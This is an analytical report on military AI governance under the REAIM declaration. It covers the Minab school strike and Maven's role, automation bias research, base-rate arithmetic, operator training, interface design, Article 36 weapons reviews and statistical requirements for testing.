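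In Iran, US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a software platform made by Palantir. It came out of Project Maven, and people often call both "Maven", as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. The system combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can also suggest targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it worked out which unit was best placed to hit a target and proposed the munitions and direction of attack. With its help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

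The published accounts largely agree that the error began because the site had changed and the intelligence record had not been updated, as Chennamkulath (2026) describes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. They differ on the part that software played.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the earliest detailed account, attributes the strike to human error. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign said that the Revolutionary Guard compound in Minab had probably been on a list that the US military had built up over decades. Analysts missed the school, even though satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance and a web search would have revealed it. Human reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Officials in the preliminary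 inquiry also thought new technology was an unlikely cause, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* repeats a different version from media reports, in which Maven took over the building's outdated military classification and nobody verified it. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. They named outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system, as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) summarised it. That headline goes further than the summary beneath it, where the AI system is only one of several contributing causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported the same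 month.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The record was probably wrong before any AI system used it, and reliance on Maven may then have removed a chance to notice the error. The September account deserves somewhat more weight on Maven's role because its sources had taken part in the full review, while the March sources spoke within three weeks of the strike. Both accounts rely largely on unnamed sources. A log of what Maven displayed for this target and what the planners did with it could settle much of the disagreement, but the Pentagon has not published one.

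Under paragraph 10, humans remain responsible for a failure even when AI is involved. People decided to rely on the software, left the record out of date, and cut the staff. Lawfare took the same view, arguing that private companies should not be expected to guard against misuse of military AI. It pointed to practices for preventing civilian harm that the Pentagon had since scrapped.

It is much harder to say which people were responsible. US Central Command maintained the target list and ran the campaign, while the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the databases. The Decoder reported that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved "multiple layers of potential missteps". This is Thompson's problem of many hands and has little to do with unpredictable machines. The remedy would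 be the one in paragraph 20, a named person in charge of each function, including routine ones such as keeping a database current.

Outside bodies have been more willing to assign responsibility, at least to the state. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would be a breach regardless of intent. In September, a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council went further and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and the state of mind as recklessness, according to passages quoted in Anzalone's *UN Report*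 (2026) on the campaigning website Antiwar.com.

That wording follows the standard from the Galić case. But the quoted passages attribute the recklessness to "the US", and a criminal court would need a particular person who knew of the risk. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission cannot prosecute anyone itself.

### What the investigation has released

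The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and planned to interview everyone from planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and on 19 May its commander said the work was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In mid-September the administration had not yet directly accepted the blame, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings.

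A shortage of evidence does not seem to explain this. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, and according to the September account, personnel knew within hours that the target was a school. Evidently the military had some records and its people could use them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than whether a person or a machine decides. In this case somebody did check, but the public, the families and much of Congress cannot see the result.

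The United States, Israel and Iran, the three governments at war, are all missing from the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of endorsers, so none of them had accepted paragraph 10, even as a political commitment. The United States was already familiar with the idea, though, having endorsed the 2024 Blueprint and called in its own Political Declaration for military AI to operate within a responsible human chain of command. Paragraph 20 asks states to consider "clear processes" for investigations but does not mention releasing the findings, so an endorser could follow it fully and still keep them secret.

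## Human judgement, operator training and interface design

Paragraph 12 concerns the human decision itself. Paragraphs 13 and 27 cover training and the design of screens and controls, which affect how well a person can make that decision. Audit trails and investigations, by contrast, help only after something has gone wrong.

### What paragraph 12 asks for

In paragraph 12 of the REAIM text, the endorsers say that decision support software is meant to "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". They also say that the nature and degree of human involvement should be appropriate, taking into account the operational context, the function, the system's technical characteristics, human factors such as training and fatigue, and the risks and benefits.

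A quartermaster can let software reorder boots unsupervised, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. A suggested target in a crowded town needs much closer attention. An operator checks less carefully at the end of a night shift than at the start, so a force that takes fatigue seriously would have to shorten shifts or slow the flow of suggestions. But the list also includes benefits, and a commander under rocket fire can argue that speed saves lives and justifies a quicker check. The paragraph sets no minimum level of human agency. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that there has to be one in the steps from finding a target to attacking it, whatever term states prefer for it.

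Software can replace human judgement without anyone deciding that it should. If an officer approves 200 suggested targets in a row without opening the images behind them, the software has in effect chosen the targets, even though the approvals are in the officer's name.

Judgement also covers questions the system was not built to answer. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants as lawful targets and still miss facts that bear on whether anyone should attack them. Philosophers call these "naked soldier" cases. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described holding his fire when an enemy soldier ran past half-dressed, clutching his trousers, although a classifier would have correctly labelled the man a lawful target.

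### Judgement, control and the loop

Human judgement means that a person weighs the evidence and decides. Human control means that a person has power over what the system does, for example by limiting where and for how long it operates, or by stopping it. People can have one without the other. A colonel who studies a target for hours exercises judgement, but may have no control over the missile after launch. A member of a gun crew with a stop button has some control, but little basis for judgement if the screen does not show what the gun is tracking.

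The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons. The phrase is meant to exclude cases in which a person presses a button without understanding the situation. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), the group itself said that "meaningful" leaves open what the control must consist of. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, distinguishes meaningful human control from "appropriate human judgement", the phrase US policy favours. On his reading, meaningful human control concerns the time and place of a particular operation, while appropriate judgement concerns a commander's ability to weigh up whether to use the technology at all. He adds that people often use the two terms interchangeably and that neither has much international agreement behind it.

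The "loop" terms describe a person's role in relation to the machine's action. They are also common outside the military. *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, from the medical informatics association AMIA, defines them in much the same way as below.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each action before it happens | An officer approves a target that software has suggested |
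| Human on the loop | Watches while the system acts, and can intervene | A ship's crew supervises a gun in automatic mode |
| Human out of the loop | Plays no part once the system is running | A naval mine detonates when a ship passes |

Usage varies. Lushenko, for instance, also describes people who supervise an algorithm's recommendations as "on" the loop. None of the terms describes how well the person does the job. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns that time pressure and complexity may make human oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful in practice". TechDispatch (2025), a bulletin on technology and data protection, likewise argues that adding a person to automated decisions in general does not by itself improve outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability.

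The declaration uses "human judgement" and "human involvement". It never uses "human control", with or without "meaningful", and never refers to humans in or on the loop. The word "control" does appear in "loss of control" and "command and control". The drafters probably chose the less contested terms on purpose, given the dispute over the legal basis for human control in the 2025 talks on autonomous weapons. "Involvement" is the weakest term available, because it covers even someone who only glances at a list.

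### The dispute over keeping a person in the loop

At the summit, Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, called the in-the-loop rule outdated. Heise described the rule as requiring that a human, not a machine, trigger a weapon. Van der Vlugt said this was "no longer true even for conventional weapon systems today". He is right about the facts, as the ship's gun shows. He wanted clearly defined responsibility along the chain of command instead. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, similarly argue that meaningful human control falls short in military settings and hinders military advantages that responsible AI could bring. They propose "meaningful human command" as a more workable idea.

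The main objection is that current practice does not show what is acceptable. A ship's gun fires at very fast objects approaching over open water, where almost any such object is a weapon and the crew could die within seconds if it did nothing. Its use there is weak evidence of what is acceptable when the target is a house in a town. Responsibility along the chain of command also cannot do everything that a check before firing does. If nobody has to look at the particular building, nobody is in a position to notice that it is a clinic, even if the rules make clear who will answer for the attack later.

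Others at the summit wanted firmer limits. Denise Garcia, speaking for the Global Commission, called for binding international rules on automated lethal weapons, and a spokesperson for the campaign Stop Killer Robots said that new law was "definitely feasible". In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC urged governments to act without delay so that people keep meaningful control over the use of force. India took a position that either side could accept. NDTV reported that its ambassador told a UN meeting in Geneva in June that human judgement and oversight must continue "throughout the AI lifecycle". This wording leaves open whether anyone must approve each shot.

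The ICRC and van der Vlugt disagree less than it seems. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and for limits on the rest, such as what they may attack, where and for how long. A gun that defends a ship against missiles could meet those limits even if nobody approves each shot. So "a human must always pull the trigger" can be outdated as a general rule while the demand for meaningful control remains reasonable. His objection is much weaker for decision-support systems, which depend on somebody reviewing their suggestions.

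### Automation bias

A person in the loop is a safeguard only if they sometimes disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something because the system didn't alert them. The opposite is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that should be followed.

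Automation bias and aversion to automation have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving the US Patriot air defence system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them to errors by the automated system combined with crews' habit of defaulting to its automatic settings. As an example of aversion, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

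A more accurate system can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators stop looking for mistakes when they almost never find any. They also check less when they are busy, according to earlier research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), and language models' fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. Language models may therefore increase automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

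The declaration does not mention automation bias, although it includes a related call for users to understand a system's limitations. The US Political Declaration explicitly asks states to train personnel to mitigate automation bias, and the May 2025 draft from the experts on autonomous weapons includes measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it.

### When most alerts are false

Operators need to know how often a system's alerts are correct to judge whether they trust it too much, and its advertised accuracy can be badly misleading. Suppose a system examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets, and correctly classifies 95 per cent of both targets and non-targets. It would raise 590 alerts, of which only 95, or about 16 per cent, would be correct.

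| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The system raises 590 alerts, of which 95, or about 16 per cent, are correct. An operator who has read "95 per cent accurate" in the manual may expect one alert in twenty to be wrong, when about five in six are.

The cause is the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines. Here it is 1 per cent, so a 5 per cent error rate on the 9,900 other objects produces far more false alerts than there are targets. If half of the 10,000 objects were real targets, the same system would raise 5,000 alerts and 4,750 would be correct. A trial with equal numbers of tanks and lorries can therefore give operators more confidence in the alerts than is justified over a real town. Cutting the error rate on the other objects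 to 1 per cent would help, but perhaps less than people expect, because the system would still raise 99 false alerts alongside the 95 correct ones.

Human review helps a great deal if there is time for it. At 40 seconds an alert, one person needs about six and a half hours to review all 590. Even a very good reviewer, who approves every real target and catches nine out of ten false alerts, would approve about 50 false alerts along with the 95 real ones, so roughly a third of the approved targets would be wrong.

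Operators who notice how many alerts are false may start ignoring them. Researchers call this disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) names false alarms as a frequent cause. The system also missed five real targets, which sit among 9,410 unflagged objects that nobody has much reason to check. If the system were instead marking hospitals and schools for planners to avoid, those five misses would be the dangerous errors, because planners might not know to avoid those buildings.

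### How people respond to machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on the subject in a security setting. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most of these rounds, after giving an answer, they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and were told whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training. They could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

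The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted a switch whether the advice was right or wrong, so the figures measure how much people relied on AI, and only indirectly how often it misled them. The survey was also conducted before most of the public had used a chatbot.

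Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could verify the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the easier rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

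The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging for the declaration, because the testing in paragraph 15 is more useful if operators adjust their trust to the results.

The study's figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. But it counts anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice, and its totals roughly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The figures therefore probably include many people who already had the right answer and kept it.

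A study of radiologists found far more deference, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

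One likely reason for the difference from West Point is that the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the radiologists worked with the suggestion in view. A targeting system that displays a red box around a building puts its operator in the radiologists' position, so the West Point figures may be too optimistic for systems of that kind.

Senior officers say they are discerning about AI. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems with varying features. Respondents trusted AI more if its use was non-lethal, if it was precise, and if it came with some human control and international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But the survey measured attitudes, and many people who describe themselves as sceptical still accept a wrong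 answer under pressure.

### What training can correct

Paragraph 13 calls for training for operators and those in the chain of command, with a familiarisation phase before they use a system in operations. It also calls for relevant personnel to take part in developing and testing systems. Operators who see a system fail in trials can learn things about it that a manual may not cover.

The West Point results are consistent with training being effective, since all cadets study decision-making and learn to work with AI, but they do not prove it. Cadets are a selected group, they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians, and they took the survey three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but no adjustment can entirely remove the effect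 of selection. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Training in AI does not make people immune to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors received its normal advice and scored 84.9 per cent on average. The others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3 per cent. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, far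 longer than the aircraft spotters, and did not have to use the tool. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not measure how much the course helped.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of a familiarisation phase. Sixty people, nearly all of whom regularly played video games, flew four simulated surveillance missions alongside an aircraft controlled by a rule-based program. Beforehand, a third read a six-page description of the program, a third had a practice round with it, and the rest learned only how to give it commands.

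People who had read about the program or practised beforehand found better tactics sooner, in particular sending the program's sturdier aircraft to inspect enemy weapons while keeping their own at a safe distance. But average scores were almost the same (1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the rest), and differences in a quiz on how the program behaved were not statistically significant. The readers tended to be too cautious, and several needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. Those who had practised experimented more but understood the program's internal rules less well. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free experimentation.

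This suggests that an armed force needs more than a manual and a briefing to fulfil the purpose of paragraph 13. A useful course on the system in the worked example would let operators work through several hundred alerts with known answers, so that they see for themselves that five in six are false. They would have to repeat the course after a software update or a move to another region, because the base rate and the typical mistakes would change.

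### What interface design can correct

In paragraph 27, the endorsers invite industry and others to address "design challenges around human-machine interaction and user interfaces proactively". The paragraph specifies no measures, but there is a fair amount of evidence on which ones work.

Having the system explain its answers, the obvious remedy for over-reliance, often helps less than expected. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Operators can check an answer more easily when a display puts last night's image of a building next to today's than when it gives a paragraph of fluent reasons, which may persuade them not to check at all.

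Interfaces can instead make people think before they accept a suggestion, using features that designers call cognitive forcing functions. Typically the system withholds its suggestion until the user has entered a judgement, as in the aircraft experiments. *AI Watchdog* reports that these features reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do, but it also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients in which three of them failed. Users also tend to dislike such features, and a crew under fire will look for ways around them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective interventions were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

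Another option is to show evidence without recommending anything. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared the two approaches and found that people performed equally well with both, but required less evidence before saying yes when they were given a recommendation. In targeting, this could mean more strikes on doubtful evidence even if the overall error rate stayed the same, and an evaluation that measured only accuracy would miss it. The participants were lay people, so the result may not carry over fully to trained analysts.

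In the worked example, a designer could replace "95 per cent accurate" with "about one in six alerts in this area is correct". The screen could also show the age of every record behind a suggestion. Seeing a record's age might have prompted somebody to question the entry for the school in Minab, although an interface cannot show information that nobody has collected.

Many of the conditions for good judgement are outside the control of operators and designers. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than is warranted, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from anyone's bias. Staffing is another such condition. They report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people, where the earlier cell had more than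 2,000. The smaller cell has a hundredth as many people who might notice that something on the screen looks wrong.

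## Legal review, risk assessment and testing before use

Operators cannot catch every mistake a system makes, so the endorsers also recommend three checks before it goes into service. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the Global Commission (GC REAIM), gives a practical reason to start early: users may have little ability to correct flaws that run throughout a system.

### Three checks and "responsible by design"

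The checks appear in paragraphs 14 to 16 of the REAIM text and answer different questions.

| Check | Para. | Question | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 14 | What could go wrong, and for whom? | A list of dangers, with a measure against each |
| TEVV | 15 | Does the system perform as required? | Error rates under stated conditions |
| Legal review | 16 | Would its use be lawful? | Approval, approval with conditions, or refusal |

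TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Testers run the system and record what it does, and evaluators judge what the results mean for the force. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it can do the job it is needed for. For example, software that finds 99 per cent of tanks in sharp photographs, as its contract required, passes verification, but it may fail validation if the army's drones send back shaky, grainy video.

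Paragraph 15 also calls for tying each system to "defined use cases" for which it has been tested and validated. A use case describes the task and the conditions, such as finding ships at sea by day. Bruun and colleagues record that states writing to the UN Secretary-General in 2025, before the summit, had already asked for well-defined use cases and clear operational boundaries.

Each check depends on the others. A lawyer needs test results to judge whether a system distinguishes soldiers from civilians well enough, and testers need a risk assessment to know which mistakes to look for. The declaration's verb for risk assessments, "consider", is therefore oddly weak. The Global Commission wrote more bluntly that armed forces always assess the risks of their systems and should make no exception for AI.

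Paragraph 9 connects the three checks through its "responsible by design" approach. GC REAIM defines a very similar term, "responsibility by design", as building ethical and legal compliance into both the technology and the organisations that use it from the start. A risk assessment at the planning stage can stop a bad idea before much money has been spent. Once the contract is signed and the crews are trained, a ministry will be much more reluctant to accept that the idea was bad.

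Most governments will face this problem as buyers. Arguello (2026), in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, argues that the urgent task for most states is to buy and operate military AI without becoming dependent on the supplier, and she recommends due diligence before signing a contract. If a ministry learns only after signing that the supplier will not disclose its training data or allow independent tests, it cannot properly carry out the legal review, risk assessment or testing. GC REAIM wants states to use procurement contracts to make companies show early that they have reduced the risks.

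Someone also has to be responsible for each check. HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) reports that the Commission's secretariat co-hosted a workshop the day before the summit on a management tool that lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed at each stage of a system's life. Participants examined how these roles pass from one group to another and where oversight can fail during the handover.

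### Article 36 and the states it binds

The duty to review the legality of new weapons is much older than AI. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, traces it to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding projectiles. The modern rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. The duty applies in peacetime as well as in war.

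Article 36 binds the 174 parties to the Protocol, including 42 of the 45 endorsers on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list. For those 42, paragraph 16 repeats an existing duty. The other three, Pakistan, Singapore and Türkiye, have not joined the Protocol, so for them the paragraph is mainly a policy recommendation. The United States and Israel are not parties either, but both review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has said it does not regard Article 36 as customary law.

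Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the Protocol have a similar duty. The ICRC derives one from Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Buchan accepts that a state cannot meet that obligation without some review before it fields a weapon. He adds that Article 36 goes further, because it requires review from the study stage and covers all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

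Compliance seems to be poor. According to the ICRC, only 15 to 20 parties, about a tenth of the total, are publicly known to conduct their own reviews. Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* also describes the implementation of Article 36 as poor. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine countries, based on answers from their authorities. All of them except New Zealand and the United States have endorsed the declaration.

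Buchan's figure of "fewer than 20" comes from a 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*, so it may be out of date. Governments tend to classify their reviews, and some may conduct them without disclosing it, so the counts may miss some. But secrecy is unlikely to explain the absence of most of the roughly 150 remaining parties, many of which have small defence ministries and import their weapons.

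The ICRC reports that many states rely on the manufacturer's information or on another country's review. Article 36 does not allow a buyer to rely on these alone. Buchan points out that a seller's claims about accuracy may prove wrong in practice, and that the buyer may combine the weapon with equipment the seller never considered. The buyer may have joined treaties that the seller's government has not. An AI recognition system trained on one country's roads and vehicles may also perform much worse on another's.

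### What a legal reviewer looks at

A state first has to decide whether a system needs a legal review. A missile clearly does, but software that only gives advice is harder to classify. Buchan argues that such software counts as a "means" of warfare if it collects and processes information for targeting. He includes Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used in its war with Hamas. Lavender marks people as suspected fighters and Gospel marks buildings and other structures, but humans make the final decision. His test excludes navigation software and terrain maps. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a tool like Lavender or Gospel could go unreviewed there.

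Paragraph 16 covers AI-enabled "weapons, means, and methods". A state that endorses the declaration and shares Buchan's reading would therefore also review targeting software. But the paragraph defers to "relevant national laws and procedures", so a government that reviews a narrower range of systems can continue to do so.

The reviewer then checks whether a specific rule bans or limits the system and, if none does, whether its use could comply with general rules such as distinction and proportionality. A very accurate system can still raise problems here. Buchan gives the example of Where's Daddy?, software that Israel used to track people to their homes because strikes there were more likely to succeed. Even if the software never confuses two people, using it for this purpose endangers families and neighbours. He argues that a legal review would have to require a careful estimate of civilian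 harm before each attack and require commanders to consider waiting or using a smaller munition.

A reviewer can also approve a system with conditions. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed over rough ground in a storm. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the circumstances in which it is accurate. Australia's official guide provides for a finding of this kind, that a weapon is generally lawful subject to stated considerations.

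AI makes the reviewer's job harder because developers often cannot explain why a system gives the answers it does. Buchan writes that good test results without such an explanation may be "more luck than judgement". If the technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewer that the system is predictable and secure, Buchan suggests strict limits, such as defensive use only or direct human control at all times. If those limits would not be enough, the state must not field the system.

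Legal reviewers consider a system's normal or expected use and do not have to consider every possible misuse. The risk assessment in paragraph 14 can cover misuse that the legal review leaves out. For example, a lawyer may properly approve a tool for tracking armoured columns, but whoever assesses the risks should still consider what happens if a unit short of equipment uses it to track cars.

### Why one review is not enough

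Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and changes can make the same software "new" more than once. Buchan argues that a weapon needs another review only if the change is material. If a cyber defence program that worked only inside a state's own networks gains the ability to strike back at an enemy's, the state must review it again, but it need not re-review a drone that engineers make lighter to save fuel. He rejects the view that states must keep reviewing AI systems throughout their lives. Australia's guide, however, extends the review of autonomous weapons from their inception through their time in service.

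Buchan's test is hard to apply to retraining, in which developers adjust a model on new examples, often to correct a known weakness. Retraining can greatly change the mistakes a model makes without changing its stated function. The same update may make a model better at recognising tanks and worse at recognising ambulances, and nobody can see this by reading the list of changes.

Repeating the full legal review after every update would overwhelm most ministries, but repeating it only after an obvious change of function would miss updates that cause more errors with ambulances. A sensible compromise is to repeat the tests after every update and the legal review if an important error rate gets worse. GC REAIM recommends something close to this: a repeatable validation process after significant updates, more frequent testing of systems that learn while in use, and legal audits after deployment.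 Buchan agrees that a state must review a weapon again if its own legal obligations change.

A system can also become less reliable without being modified. If farmers in a war zone start welding steel plates onto their lorries, a recogniser that was safe may become dangerous within months. On Buchan's reading, Article 36 probably does not require a new review, because the weapon has not changed. Paragraph 14 does cover this case, calling for updates to risk assessments as "operational environments and threat landscapes evolve".

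### How many trials are enough

Suppose an army requires that a recognition system mistake fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for military ones. If testers show it 500 civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes, that is only weak evidence that it meets the requirement. A system with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000, which would not meet it, would still get through 500 trials without an error about 61 per cent of the time.

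If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough trials that a system with an error rate of 0.1 per cent would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Showing that the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 error-free trials. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate after *n* trials without an error is about 3 ÷ *n*. The 500 trials therefore showed only that the rate was below about 0.6 per cent.

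The number rises quickly if the system makes even one mistake, or if the army wants a lower rate.

| Errors during the test | To show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 trials | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,740 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,290 | 63,000 |

A ministry that insists on a perfect score will also reject many systems that are good enough. A system with a true error rate of 0.05 per cent, half the maximum the army allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a mistake. The ministry can avoid this by running a longer test that allows a few errors, but this costs more.

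Developers can unintentionally make the calculation misleading by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. If they test 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 64 per cent. The final test therefore has to be run on a version that they have already chosen, using examples that they have never seen.

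The assumption that trials are independent is often the weakest. A drone can record 3,000 pictures in a few minutes, but if they all show the same 40 lorries in the same sunlight, they are not 3,000 separate trials. If 30 flights each produce 100 pictures, and results from the same flight have a correlation of 0.1, the usual formula for clustered samples gives 3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1), so the pictures are worth about as much as 275 independent ones. Even if the system made no errors, the upper limit on its error rate would be roughly 1.1 per cent, more than ten times what the army wanted.

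The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test. An army that spreads 3,000 error-free trials evenly over ten combinations of terrain and weather has shown an error rate below 0.1 per cent for that mixture. For each combination alone, it has only 300 trials, enough to show a rate below about 1 per cent. It also needs to count false alarms and missed targets separately, because a system that never marks anything would make no errors on civilian vehicles but would miss every real target.

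Engineers can afford to run large tests of a recogniser because they can use recorded video. Firing 3,000 missiles to test a complete weapon would be too expensive, so they combine a few live firings with simulations. The simulations help only if they resemble reality, so someone has to test that too.

### One system through all three checks

In this invented example, an army wants software that finds armoured vehicles in drone video and marks them for an operator. It begins with the risk assessment, before choosing a supplier. Paragraph 14 names legal, humanitarian and operational risks, and the assessors find some of each:

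- The software might mark tractors, ambulances or buses, and an operator in a hurry might accept the mark.
- It might mark a vehicle whose crew is surrendering, because it recognises vehicles and not intentions.
- Both sides use the same old model of tank, so it might mark the army's own.
- The enemy might put out wooden decoys to waste the army's missiles.

The assessors tie each risk to a measure. Testers must include ambulances and farm machinery in their tests. Operators must check the position of friendly units before passing on a mark, and their training covers surrender. The decoys stay on the list as a risk the army accepts because they endanger few people.

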